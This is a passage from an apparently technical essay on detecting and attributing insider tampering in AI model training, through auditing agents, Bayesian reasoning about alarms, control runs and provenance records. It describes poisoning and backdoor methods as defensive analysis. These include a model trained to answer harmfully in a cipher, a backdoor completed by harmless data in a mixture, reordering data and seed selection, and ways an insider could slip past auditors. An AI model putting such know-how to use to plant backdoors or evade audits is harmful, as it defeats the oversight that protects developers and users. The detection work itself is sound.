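A simple correction is to divide the 5 percent among the tests. Each measure would then need a shift so large that chance produces it only 0.125 percent of the time, or about 3.2 standard errors. In the refusal example, the drop would have to be nearly 11 points. This correction makes false flags rare, but it would also miss most smaller shifts caused by tampering. It would miss fewer of them if the auditor named a few measures before looking at any scores, because the 5 percent would be divided among fewer tests.

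Real measures are rarely independent. The Greek model's low-scoring run, for example, both did worse at logic and left out the requested final line more often. When measures move together, the chance of at least one false flag is below 87 percent, but false flags tend to occur together. An investigator may then count several flags as separate pieces of evidence when one unlucky run produced them all. In the invented case, the drop in refusals, the flattery and the warmth toward the cloud firm might share a single cause, which might be chance.

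Checking a finding on fresh prompts prevents some false findings. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) studies audits that search many groups of prompts for one on which a model fails unusually often. To count false findings, the researchers shuffled the failures among the prompts 50,000 times, so that any remaining link between a group and the failures was due to chance. False findings were less common when the link also had to appear in data that the search hadn't used.

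An auditor could do the same by looking for suspicious shifts with half of the prompts and checking them with the other half. This would catch shifts that came from the chance selection of prompts, but not those that came from chance in training. If an unlucky seed made the updated model warmer toward the cloud firm, it would still be warmer on fresh prompts, and only further training runs could show that the recipe doesn't usually have this effect.

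### What a real shift is worth

The drop in refusals would be weak evidence of tampering even if it passed all of these checks, because developers retrain models to change them, and authorized changes have side effects. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, about 61 percent of the harmlessly fine-tuned versions became markedly more willing to comply with harmful requests. If tampering always had this effect, the likelihood ratio favoring tampering over harmless fine-tuning would still be only 1/0.61, or about 1.6.

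A company that includes refusals in its training data would probably see fewer such accidents, which would raise the ratio. The ratio would also be higher for a shift that has fewer innocent causes than a drop in refusals. But an auditor who wants strong evidence needs a test that responds to tampering and rarely to anything else, so the auditor has to know how often it gives false alarms.

### An auditing agent and its false alarms

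Some companies let customers fine-tune their models by uploading a dataset, and an attacker can use this service to remove a model's safeguards. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) introduces an AI agent that investigates fine-tuning jobs before anyone uses the new model. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and had access to the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned model. It could read and summarize the data, question the two models side by side, run a benchmark of 330 harmful prompts and write code. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

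Egler and her co-authors tested the agent on eight adversarial models and five benign ones. The attacks were hard to spot. In one, the model learned to give harmful answers in a cipher, so it behaved well unless prompted in that cipher. In another, only 1 percent of the training examples were adversarial. The benign datasets included general instructions, questions about proteins, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching. The agent audited each model 20 times, for 160 audits of adversarial models and 100 of benign ones.

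With all its tools and an alarm threshold of 9, the agent detected 56.2 percent of the attacks and raised false alarms in 1 percent of the benign audits. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, the same configuration detected only 6.2 percent. There was only one false alarm in the 100 benign audits, so avoiding one harmless model's high score reduced detections from about 90 to 10.

Other configurations were less fragile. Without the summaries or the ability to run code, the agent detected 45.3 percent of the attacks with no false alarms. But the researchers tried nine combinations of tools, and a combination picked as the best of nine after seeing the results will probably do a little worse when tested again.

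The 1 percent false-alarm rate would be uncertain even if all 100 benign audits were independent, since one alarm in 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.03 to 5.4 percent. But the audits weren't independent, because they covered only five models and the agent tended to misjudge particular ones. It gave the protein model high scores because it misclassified the data as teaching false medical information, and another audit of that model could easily repeat the mistake.

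Five benign models are also too few to represent the range of legitimate updates. Even if 45 percent of legitimate updates had some feature that misled the agent, a random sample of five would contain none of them about 5 percent of the time. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) sets a more demanding standard of 320 clean updates. If the reviewer flags at most 9 of them, the researchers can say with 95 percent confidence that the false-alarm rate for updates of that kind is below 5 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent, at the same confidence, would take about 300 clean updates with no alarms.

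Some of the agent's false alarms flagged a real danger. The Kashmiri model occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning on the general instructions can also weaken safeguards. An alarm about such damage is useful to a company deciding whether to release a model, but it counts as false for an auditor trying to attribute the damage, because nobody intended the harm. The study therefore measures how well the agent distinguishes attacks from a few harmless jobs, which is easier than distinguishing an insider's sabotage from a colleague's careless but approved dataset.

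### From an alarm to a probability

An alarm's false-alarm rate is how often it goes off for models that have not been tampered with. When a model sets off the alarm, the chance that it was tampered with also depends on how common tampering is, so a 1 percent false-alarm rate does not mean that tampering is 99 percent likely.

Write T for tampering, N for no tampering and A for an alarm. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each explanation once the alarm has sounded:

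P(T | A) = P(A | T) · P(T) / P(A)

P(N | A) = P(A | N) · P(N) / P(A).

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(A), which is hard to know:

P(T | A) / P(N | A) = [P(A | T) / P(A | N)] × [P(T) / P(N)].

The odds of tampering after the alarm equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. The probability of tampering before considering the evidence is called the prior. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

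At face value, Egler, Schulman and Carlini's figures give a likelihood ratio of 0.562/0.01, or about 56. If one update in 1,000 involves tampering, an alarm raises the odds of tampering from 1:999 to about 56:999, a probability of about 5 percent. If one update in 100 does, the probability after an alarm is about 36 percent.

The figure is low because legitimate updates far outnumber tampered ones. Out of 100,000 updates, 100 would involve tampering, and the agent would catch 56 of them. It would also raise about 999 false alarms among the 99,900 legitimate updates, so only 56 of about 1,055 alarms would be correct. The same problem arises with any detector. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the example of a program that detects AI-written essays. The share of flagged essays that are in fact AI-written rises from about 16 to 95 percent purely because AI-written essays become more common.

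The agent misses 43.8 percent of attacks and passes 99 percent of benign models, so a clean audit has a likelihood ratio of 0.438/0.99, or about 0.44. A clean result therefore cuts the odds of tampering by a little more than half.

| Probability of tampering before the audit | After an alarm | After a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.56% | 0.0044% |
| 0.1% | 5.3% | 0.044% |
| 1% | 36% | 0.44% |
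| 10% | 86% | 4.7% |

The probabilities in the last column are low mainly because those in the first column are low. If there were good reason to put the chance of tampering at 10 percent before the audit, a clean result would still leave it at nearly 5 percent. The figure also averages over eight attacks. The agent was worst at detecting a model that had learned from number sequences written by a misaligned model, so a clean audit gives much less reassurance about that attack than about the others.

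An alarm at the strict setting may be only weak evidence of tampering. There were no false alarms in 100 audits, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. Dividing the 6.2 percent detection rate by 3 percent gives a likelihood ratio of only about 2, while dividing it by the observed rate of zero gives an infinite ratio. A clean audit at the same setting has a ratio of about 0.94, so it is almost no evidence against tampering.

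The false-alarm rate at the ordinary setting is also highly uncertain. If it were 5.4 percent, the likelihood ratio would be about 10, and an alarm would raise a prior of 0.1 percent to only about 1 percent.

Other audits have had far lower ratios. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), people reading records of research flagged 30 of the 55 cases that contained sabotage and 17 of the 49 that didn't, a ratio of about 1.6. If 1 percent of such work contained sabotage, a flag would raise the probability of sabotage to only 1.6 percent. In *RSI Control* (2026), an AI auditor flagged 68 percent of tampered models and 36 percent of benign ones. Most of the false alarms occurred because it mistook ordinary narrow training for something planted.

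### Why several alarms do not multiply

If one alarm has a likelihood ratio of 56, it is tempting to give two alarms a ratio of 56 × 56, or about 3,100. That would turn a prior of 1 in 1,000 into a probability of about 76 percent. But multiplying is valid only if the alarms are independent once we know whether somebody tampered with the model. In general, the ratio for two alarms A₁ and A₂ is

[P(A₁ | T) / P(A₁ | N)] × [P(A₂ | A₁, T) / P(A₂ | A₁, N)].

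The second factor depends on the chance of another false alarm after a first, and that chance can be far above 1 percent.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one legitimate update in 20 contains something that confuses the agent, such as technical data that resembles false medical advice. The agent raises an alarm in 20 percent of its audits of these updates and never for other legitimate ones, so its overall false-alarm rate is 1 percent, as in the experiment. If a legitimate update has set off one alarm, it must be one of the confusing ones, so the chance of a second alarm is 20 percent. Suppose also that the agent raises an alarm in 56.2 percent of its audits of a tampered model, independently in each audit. The second alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 0.562/0.20, or about 2.8. Together the two alarms have a ratio of about 158, which raises a prior of 1 in 1,000 to about 14 percent,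 compared with 76 percent if false alarms were independent.

Repeating an audit can still help, because some of the agent's errors are random. Egler and her co-authors had another agent read the results of ten audits, investigate further and give its own score. With access to only the data and the two models, this pooled audit detected 49.4 percent of attacks with no false alarms, while a single audit with the same access detected 5.6 percent. But pooling can't remove a misunderstanding that all ten audits share, and the result still depends on the same five benign models.

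An auditor will usually learn more from a different kind of evidence than from more of the same kind. Suppose the auditing agent raises an alarm, the entity-swap test shows a preference for the cloud firm, and the firm's name ranks high when the auditor compares the checkpoints' internals. One approved dataset about cloud computing could produce all three results. A missing approval record for that dataset would add much more evidence of tampering, because legitimate data that affects these tests doesn't normally cause records to go missing.

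### The missing prior

Nobody has a well-founded prior for insider tampering. The known cases, such as the unauthorized edits to Grok's prompt and the sabotage ByteDance alleged, are only those that somebody noticed and made public, so a secret loyalty that worked as planned would be missing from the count. The number of legitimate changes is also unknown, because companies don't publish how many datasets, reward models and settings they change in a year.

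Even a complete count of past cases might be a poor guide to the current rate of tampering. A model that hundreds of millions of people rely on is more tempting to an attacker than a research prototype was, and better safeguards could discourage attacks or push attackers toward methods that are harder to find. The rate also depends on whether the auditor counts individual changes or whole releases. If each change that looks approved has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being tampering, a release that combines 500 of them has about a 1 in 200 chance of containing tampering.

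Experiments can't establish the prior probability of tampering in real audits because the researchers choose how often it occurs in their tests. Eight of the 13 models in Egler, Schulman and Carlini's study were adversarial, and Sheshadri and colleagues planted a behavior in every model. In the transcript study, the researchers told auditors to start from a 50 percent chance of sabotage, and they point out that no auditor would know the prior so well in a real audit.

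Investigators also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. In the invented case, the company started looking because the updated model praised the cloud firm. If the security team has already raised its prior because of that praise, an alarm that the auditing agent raises for the same reason adds very little. The engineer's former job at the firm is separate evidence, but its weight depends on how many innocent colleagues have similar histories, and there might be dozens at a company that hires widely from cloud firms.

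An auditor who has no prior probability for tampering can still report how high it would have to be to support a given conclusion. With a likelihood ratio of 56, an alarm makes tampering more likely than not only if the prior was above 1 in 57. For the alarm to make tampering 95 percent likely, the prior would have to be about 25 percent, which few people would accept for an ordinary update with no other evidence of tampering.

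The threshold for acting can be much lower than that. Egler and her co-authors put the cost of a simple audit at about $1, compared with $120 for the average fine-tuning job. Even a 5 percent chance of tampering would justify repeating the audit, reading the suspicious data and checking who approved it, but not accusing the engineer, because 19 of every 20 people accused at that probability would be innocent.

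## Control runs: retraining to find which change caused the shift

An alarm can be evidence of tampering without showing which part of the training changed the model's behavior. A company that still has its data and code can look for the cause with a control run, in which it retrains the model with only one factor changed and compares the result with the original.

Suppose the update in the invented case made two declared changes: the new reward model and a new set of example answers about business software. The training team thinks the reward model made the assistant favor the cloud firm. The security team suspects the example answers, which were prepared by the engineer who once worked for the firm.

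### A comparison with a run that never happened

If the example answers caused the preference, then the model would have favored the firm less without them. Nobody trained the model without them, so the claim compares a real run with one that never took place. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, give the usual definition of the influence of some examples z in a dataset D:

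influence(z) = m(D) − m(D without z),

where m is the measured behavior of the model that results from training on that data.

They object that this definition ignores the ordinary variation between runs, and that each side of the subtraction should be a distribution of possible models. Two distributions can differ even when their averages are close. In a toy prediction task, removing one data point barely moved the average prediction but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. Similarly, a poisoned dataset might leave most runs unaffected but produce a strong loyalty in one run out of ten. An auditor who averaged a few control runs would probably miss this effect.

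*MAGIC* (2025) introduces a method for predicting how a specific model would have behaved with different training data, rather than how a newly trained one would behave on average. The specific model is the more natural thing to ask about after an incident, because it is the one the public uses. But an auditor who retrains usually has to compare averages, because the difference between two single runs can be due to chance. If ordinary variation between runs has a standard deviation of 2 points, comparing one run with the change to one without it gives a standard error of 2.8 points. Using four runs of each reduces it to 1.4 points.

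Different control runs test different explanations.

| Control run | How it differs from the original | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun of the declared recipe | In nothing the company has declared | Whether an undeclared step shaped the model |
| Leave-one-out run | One declared change is missing | Whether that change mattered |
| Placebo run | Similar harmless content replaces the suspect content | Whether the content mattered, or any similar training would have done the same |
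| Re-sourced run | Independent people gather the same kind of data again | Whether the declared data contained poison |

### Rerunning the declared recipe

Suppose someone fine-tuned the finished checkpoint for an extra hour, and the recipe doesn't mention it. A faithful rerun of the recipe should produce a model without the effects of that fine-tuning.

*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this test for customers who rent a cloud provider's computers and can't watch the training. The customer divides the training into short segments. One server runs all of them, and servers from other providers repeat some of them from the same checkpoints. The customer then measures how differently the resulting models behave. Models from honest servers behave similarly, while a server that has been training in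 a backdoor returns a model that differs more.

With eight honest and eight malicious servers, the method identified 99.6 percent of the malicious ones. Most of these tests used image classifiers, which are far smaller than a modern language model. The short segments matter because chance differences accumulate with every step, so over a whole run an honest copy might drift as far from the original as a tampered one.

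Checking everything this way is expensive. If an attacker manipulates a single step, the chance of catching it equals the share of steps that the customer checks. In the researchers' example, checking five of 45 segments would catch the manipulation about 11 percent of the time, and using two extra servers for the checks would add about 22 percent to the cost of training.

The method also assumes that the dishonest servers don't cooperate or plant the same backdoor. That assumption is weaker inside one company, where every machine may run the same altered training code, so all the reruns would agree. A faithful rerun also reproduces the effects of any poison in the declared data. The declaration must include the order of the data too, because an attacker can plant a backdoor just by reordering clean examples, as Jia and colleagues point out.

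### Why a rerun rarely gives the same weights

Rerunning training usually doesn't produce exactly the same weights, which makes testing for undeclared steps much harder. Computers round after each operation, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions, and that order can vary between runs. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each result rounds back to 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

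*OPEN-1B* (2026) explains that a graphics processor may split one long sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combine the pieces in a pattern that depends on the hardware. When a model generates text, the pattern also depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the processor handles together. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) calls variation in batch size the largest source of the problem. The differences can add up. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites measurements in which the accuracy of a model with 7 billion weights differed by as much as nine percentage points depending on the batch size and on the number and generation of processors.

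Engineers can remove much of this variation. *OPEN-1B* distinguishes determinism (the same result every time on one machine) from bitwise reproducibility (the same result on different hardware too). Its team released a tool that lets anyone check any step of the model's pretraining on several common kinds of processor. Among larger developers, DeepSeek has made the training system for DeepSeek-V4 deterministic from end to end, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*.

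If the training system is reproducible, an auditor could rerun the declared recipe and check whether the weights match. Single steps could be verified against a provenance record in the same way. Matching weights would rule out an undeclared step that changed them. If the weights differ, the cause would still be unknown, since a forgotten software update could produce a mismatch as easily as sabotage could.

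Reproducibility helps much less with the other control runs. Once the auditor removes a dataset, the remaining examples fall into different batches, and the rounding differs from then on. The new run differs from the original by chance as well as because of the missing dataset, so the auditor still needs several runs of each kind.

### Leaving out one change at a time

In the invented case, the company could train the model without the new reward model, then train it again without the new example answers. Removing a dataset also shrinks the training data, which might affect behavior by itself, so a fair comparison would include runs that remove the same amount of data at random. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) made this comparison for image generators. Deleting the training images its method rated most important changed the retrained models more, and more consistently, than deleting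 the same number at random.

Leave-one-out runs are easy to interpret if each change acts separately, but changes can interact. Suppose the company counts how often the assistant recommends the cloud firm in 100 requests for hosting advice. It trains models with all four combinations of the two changes, repeating the runs enough that chance hardly affects the counts.

| | Old reward model | New reward model |
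|---|---|---|
| Without the suspect examples | 10 | 16 |
| With the suspect examples | 11 | 24 |

The update as a whole raised the count by 14. The reward model alone adds 6 and the examples alone add 1, so if the two effects simply added up, the updated model would score 17. It scores 24. The difference is the interaction:

24 − 16 − 11 + 10 = 7.

The security team can say that removing the examples lowers the count by 8, from 24 to 16. The training team can reply that the examples alone raise it by only 1, and that removing the reward model lowers it by 13. Both teams are right. The two reductions add up to 21, more than the whole shift, because each includes the interaction of 7. There is therefore no single answer to which change caused the shift.

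The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing up a joint result, gives each change its average contribution over all possible orders of adding them. The reward model contributes 6 if added first and 13 if added second, an average of 9.5. The examples contribute 1 or 8, an average of 4.5. These shares add up to 14, which is convenient for a report. But the rule gives each change half of the interaction by convention, and nothing about the training makes an equal split the right way to assign blame.

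It is better to ask a more specific question, such as whether withdrawing the examples would solve the problem. Withdrawing them would lower the count to 16, still 6 above where it started. If the examples turn out to be unauthorized, the natural comparison is with the model the company meant to release, trained with the new reward model and without the suspect examples. By that measure the tampering added 8 recommendations, and the Shapley share of 4.5 would understate the damage. But the auditor needs to know which change was authorized before choosing this comparison, and control runs can't show that.

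Interactions are also harder to measure than single effects, because the calculation combines the errors of four averages. If single runs have a standard deviation of 2, an interaction estimated from one run of each combination has a standard error of 4, so a result of 7 could easily be chance. Four runs of each combination would halve the standard error but require 16 training runs. Testing every combination is impractical for a release with ten changes, which has 1,024 of them.

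### Poison that works only in the mixture

OpenAI's flattering update may have come from an interaction between changes. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) demonstrate such an interaction much more cleanly in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told the open model Qwen3-8B to respond only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German, even when the prompt mentioned Michael.

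The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the same model had written for other users, without the German instruction. A model trained on the mixture answered in German to 72 percent of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on the clean lists alone did not have this effect. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the mixture did not have it either, so the extra training does not explain the result.

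Their proposed explanation is that in the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together. Training can therefore link German to the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the task without the hidden influence of the German instruction, which leaves the name as the only feature that predicts it. A simple regression model expresses this as

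L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

L is the share of the trait that passes to the new model when a prompt contains the trigger. The terms n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and q = 1, L is about 0.03 for the 5,000 poisoned lists alone and 0.76 with 100,000 clean lists added. Since the researchers chose these constants for illustration, the closeness of 0.76 to 72 percent isn't evidence for the formula, but the formula does show how harmless data can complete a backdoor.

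An auditor who tested the suspicious lists by themselves would have cleared them. Leave-one-out runs would also have been confusing, because removing either dataset ends the German answers, so the clean lists look as responsible as the poisoned ones. Suspect data has to be tested inside the full recipe. Otherwise, an insider who knew what approved data would go into the mix could take advantage of the auditor.

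### Bad medical advice and its placebo

Even if removing a dataset removes the shift, its content may not be responsible, since further training of any kind can change a model. A placebo run tests for this. The best worked example for behavioral shifts is an experiment by Ciaperoni and colleagues, who start from a formal definition. They describe a model's history as a sequence of checkpoints M₀, M₁, …, M_T, in which an intervention such as fine-tuning turns each checkpoint into the next. B(M) is a measure of some behavior. A shift occurs at step t if

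|B(M_t) − B(M_{t−1})| > ε_B,

where ε_B is the chosen threshold.

Their main reference model was a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights. They fine-tuned one copy on bad medical advice, which played down symptoms and discouraged people from getting help in time. As a placebo, they fine-tuned another copy with the same settings on correct medical advice. They then gave all three models 93 prompts describing urgent medical situations and searched the answers for phrases recommending immediate care. The threshold for a shift was 10 points.

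| Model | Answers recommending urgent care | Change from the reference model | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 29.0% | | |
| Trained on bad advice | 10.8% | −18.3 points | −29.0 to −8.6 |
| Trained on good advice (placebo) | 36.6% | +7.5 points | −4.3 to 18.3 |

The bad advice clearly lowered the rate. Random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the drop, because three fine-tuning runs with different seeds all ended between 8.6 and 10.8 percent.

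The placebo result is much less definite. Its interval includes zero, so the researchers call the change not significant, but the interval is nearly 23 points wide. The good advice might have lowered the rate by as much as 4 points or raised it by as much as 18, which is about how much the bad advice lowered it. With 93 prompts, the experiment can't show that ordinary medical fine-tuning doesn't change the behavior.

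Comparing the two fine-tuned models directly gives stronger evidence. The model trained on bad advice scored 25.8 points below the placebo, which was trained on good advice (interval −37.6 to −14.0). Both had the same kind of training on the same subject, so the quality of the advice must account for most of this gap. The gap may still overstate how much the bad advice lowered the original model's score, because the good advice may have raised the placebo's.

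The choice of placebo also determines what the comparison can show. In a second experiment, with a Llama model of 8 billion weights, the placebo was a copy fine-tuned on creative writing. The rate of urgent-care recommendations was 46.2 percent for the reference model, 48.4 percent for the placebo and 2.2 percent for the model trained on bad advice, so fine-tuning in general is very unlikely to be the cause. But this placebo can't show whether the drop came from the bad advice or from medical training of any sort, as a placebo trained on good medical advice could.

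The researchers then added the words "but it's probably something serious" to each prompt. This made the reference model recommend urgent care significantly more often, while the model trained on bad advice hardly changed. The placebo, a model trained on creative writing, didn't respond significantly either. Without it, one would naturally blame the bad advice for the lack of response. Ciaperoni and colleagues conclude that the lost sensitivity was not specific to the medical training. That seems a little too strong, because the difference between the two fine-tuned models was −3.2 points with an interval from −12.9 to 7.5, which is too wide to settle the question.

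In both experiments, the researchers had chosen the harmful data themselves, so they knew in advance which dataset to replace and what a harmless version would look like. An auditor of a real release would have to find the suspect dataset among many, then guess which part of its content caused the shift. If the auditor guessed wrong, the replacement might still contain the harmful content.

### Finding the change inside the model

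Ciaperoni and colleagues also looked for the part of the small Qwen model that produced the shift, using activation patching, which copies one model's activations into another while it writes an answer. The two checkpoints differed most at the third-to-last of the 24 layers. Replacing the bad-advice model's activations there with the reference model's raised its rate of urgent-care recommendations from 10.8 to 22.6 percent, a gain of 11.8 points with an interval from 2.2 to 20.4. Patching an early layer instead gave no significant gain. Copying in the other direction lowered the reference model's rate from 29.0 to 10.8 percent.

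This is good evidence that the difference at that layer affects the behavior. It is weaker evidence of where the change began, because a layer so close to the output has already received the effects of every earlier layer. The researchers note that, in their larger models, patching the last layer would trivially reproduce the reference model's answers.

Patching can show how the updated model produces its answers, but not which training led to them. The evidence that bad advice caused the shift comes from the placebo.

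### Dating the onset

If the company saved checkpoints during training, it can measure the behavior at each one to find out when the shift began. Ciaperoni and colleagues require this for a full explanation of a shift, but they analyzed no intermediate checkpoints and list the onset as unresolved.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, did follow such a sequence. They continued pretraining Qwen models on texts about 52 facts. Some of the texts gave false answers, such as that tigers are the fastest animals. The models' preferences often stayed steady for a long time and then changed abruptly. When all the texts were false, preferences changed visibly after about 1,000 of the 12,000 steps. When only a tenth were false, the models preferred the false answer in at most 9 percent of cases at the end of training.

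An auditor should therefore expect a delay between the start of the poisoning and its visible effect. The data in use when the behavior changed may be unrelated to the change, since the data that caused it may have entered training much earlier. If the change depends on an interaction between factors, the last one introduced will look like the cause even if it is harmless. Measuring a clean run at the same steps would help the auditor see when the two runs began to diverge.

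Dates are more useful for ruling out a suspected cause. If the assistant already favored the cloud firm before the engineer's examples entered the training, those examples didn't start it. Knowing when the shift began also reduces the compute needed for other control runs, since they can start from the last checkpoint before the suspect data instead of from the beginning.

### Reinforcement learning writes its own data

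A model in reinforcement learning trains on its own answers, so a small early difference changes what it writes next, which changes the next update, and so on. Two runs can therefore drift apart even with the same prompts and reward model. Deterministic text generation helps an auditor repeat the original run, and *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) aims for the same consistency when reinforcement learning is split across processors in different ways. But the runs will still diverge once the auditor deliberately removes something from the training.

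Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, points out that training "without this update" can mean two things when a model learns from its own answers. In a replay, the auditor removes the update but still trains on the answers the original model wrote afterward. In a fresh continuation, the altered model writes new answers and trains on those. Both methods would give the same result with a fixed dataset, but in reinforcement learning the update's measured effect can differ between them, even in direction.

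In an invented example, a model's warmth toward the cloud firm starts at 5, and an early reward raises it to 15. A later judge penalizes every answer that praises the firm. By then the model praises it constantly, so the penalties lower its warmth by 14, to 1. In a replay without the early reward, the model starts at 5 but still receives all the logged answers and their penalties, so it ends at −9, and the early reward seems to have added 10 points. In a fresh continuation, also without the early reward, the model rarely praises the firm, loses only 2 points to penalties and ends at 3. By this comparison, the early reward lowered the final warmth by 2.

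Rege proves that replaying cannot, in general, recover the result of a fresh continuation. An auditor with only the logs can therefore replay them to check whether they produce the released weights, which is the right test for undeclared steps. To find out how the model would have turned out without the early reward, the auditor has to retrain it several times without that reward.

### Smaller runs as stand-ins

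Retraining the largest models repeatedly may cost too much. Data teams at leading companies already avoid the expense by testing datasets on small proxy models, and the results often hold for larger ones. In *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), models with 57 million weights responded to changes in the training data much as models with 760 million did, although training the smaller models took 1/175 as much computing.

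The agreement between small and large runs can be fragile. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared two versions of a dataset on a model with 125 million weights. Raising the learning rate (the size of each training step) slightly changed which version was better. A tiny learning rate gave more reliable results, and the small model then ranked 23 ways of preparing data in nearly the same order as a carefully tuned model with a billion weights (rank correlation above 0.95).

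These studies concern general quality after pretraining, such as how well a model predicts ordinary text. A planted loyalty may behave very differently when everything is scaled down. In the experiment with German answers, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones to learn the backdoor. A control run a tenth of that size, with the same proportions, would contain only about 50, which is probably too few. Clarke and colleagues found that the same fraction of poisoned data could work in a large training set and have no effect in a small one. The effect also disappeared in another model when they replaced the usual training algorithm with a simpler one.

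A small control run that reproduces the shift is therefore useful evidence about the cause. A run that doesn't reproduce it provides little evidence, unless the auditor has planted a similar behavior and shown that a run of that size can detect it.

### Gathering the data again

If the declared data is poisoned, rerunning the recipe will poison the new model too. The company could instead ask people who have no access to the original examples to write a new set from the same instructions. If models trained on the new set no longer favor the cloud firm, something in the original examples probably caused the preference. The cause may not be malicious, since whoever wrote the originals may have just liked the firm. The preference could also disappear because the new examples are worse or mention hosting less often, so the auditor should check that the two sets match in such respects.

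Independent replacement examples are hard to get because models write so much training data. If the same teacher model writes both sets of examples, both may carry the same hidden trait, in which case replacing one with the other won't change the result. Reading the examples may not reveal the trait, as with the number lists that contained no German. This kind of transfer seems to require a teacher and a student that started from the same initial weights, so using a teacher from an unrelated model family should prevent it. An unrelated teacher could still pass on an ordinary bias through what its examples say, perhaps one it learned from the first teacher's published answers.

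The reference model can be contaminated too. Suppose an earlier insider gave it a dormant loyalty to the cloud firm, which almost any further chat training would bring out. Retraining on the suspect examples, the placebo or the re-sourced examples would then produce the same preference. An auditor would correctly conclude that the engineer's examples made no difference, but might also conclude, wrongly, that nobody had tampered with the model. Repeating the runs from an earlier version of the model could expose the mistake, but if the contamination goes back to pretraining, the company would have to redo pretraining as well.

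Software engineers face a similar problem with compilers, the programs that turn source code into runnable files. A subverted compiler can insert malicious code into other programs and into new versions of itself, so the source code looks clean while every compiled copy stays infected. Part of the usual defense is a reproducible build. Independent people compile the same source and check that their files match bit for bit. Like rerunning a declared training recipe, this reveals undeclared steps, but if everyone uses the same subverted compiler, the files will match and all be infected.

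Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC)* describes a solution. In the simplest case, where a compiler is supposed to have compiled itself, the investigator follows three steps.

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler. The resulting program will differ from the suspect file, because different compilers write different machine code, but it should do the same job.
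2. Use that program to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect file. If the source code is an accurate description of the suspect compiler, the two should be identical.

This requires the suspect compiler to be deterministic. The second compiler can contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect this test. An attacker would therefore have to subvert both compilers, and the investigator can choose the second one after the attack. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one that had been deliberately infected.

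A match shows only that the source code corresponds to the file, so someone still has to read the source for unwanted behavior. In 2016, for example, users discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding code to their programs that reported usage data. Wheeler notes that his method would not typically detect such code. Checking for unwanted behavior is harder with a model, because reading the training data may not reveal what the model will learn from it.

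Training also has no equivalent of the second compilation. Two correct compilers produce different files in the first compilation, but those files must do the same job, so the second can produce identical results. Two untampered teacher models can give different but acceptable answers to the same prompt, and students trained on those answers will differ too. An auditor who switches to an unrelated teacher therefore has no exact result to check against, and must use repeated runs to judge whether the remaining difference is larger than a legitimate change of teacher would produce.

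## Provenance records: showing which data and steps produced the weights

Every control run starts from the company's declaration of what went into the original training. If someone left a dataset off that declaration, an auditor could remove or replace everything listed and still miss the data that caused the behavior to change. The auditor can check the declaration against a provenance record, which is a tamper-evident record of the data, code and steps that produced a checkpoint, and of who approved them. The record also provides evidence of whether a change was permitted, which retraining cannot.

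### What the record has to connect

In the invented case, a complete record would trace every step from the reference model to the weights the public is using. It could not have any gaps, because an insider would need only one to hide tampering.

| Part of the record | What an insider could do if it were missing |
|---|---|
| Starting weights | Start from a model that already has the loyalty |
| Training data, in order | Add, remove or reorder examples |
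| Code and settings | Alter the examples after the program loads them |
| Reward models | Substitute one that prefers the cloud firm |
| Random seed | Train several copies and keep the most useful accident |
| Checkpoints along the way | Slip in an extra hour of fine-tuning |
| Released weights and system prompt | Swap the model or its prompt after the audit |
| Approval of each change | Run a change that nobody approved |

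The random seed is worth recording because someone can use it to shift the model's behavior without changing the data. If the model's warmth toward the firm varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, someone who trains ten copies with different seeds and keeps the warmest gains about 3 points on average.

Banerjee and Aarne would also record every filter and edit that a company applies to its data and, for model-written examples, which model wrote each one. For each training step, they suggest storing some or all of the weights before and after, the settings, the seed, the batch of examples, and the state of the optimizer (the part of the program that turns errors into weight changes). They expect this to create major storage bottlenecks. A model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, so saving it after each of 10,000 steps would take 2 million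 gigabytes. A practical record therefore has to store something much smaller than the weights.

### Hashes, signatures and append-only logs

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, often 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. If an approver notes a dataset's hash in March, an auditor can hash the file the company used in May and check whether it is the same file. The hash doesn't reveal the contents, so a company can publish it and keep the data private.

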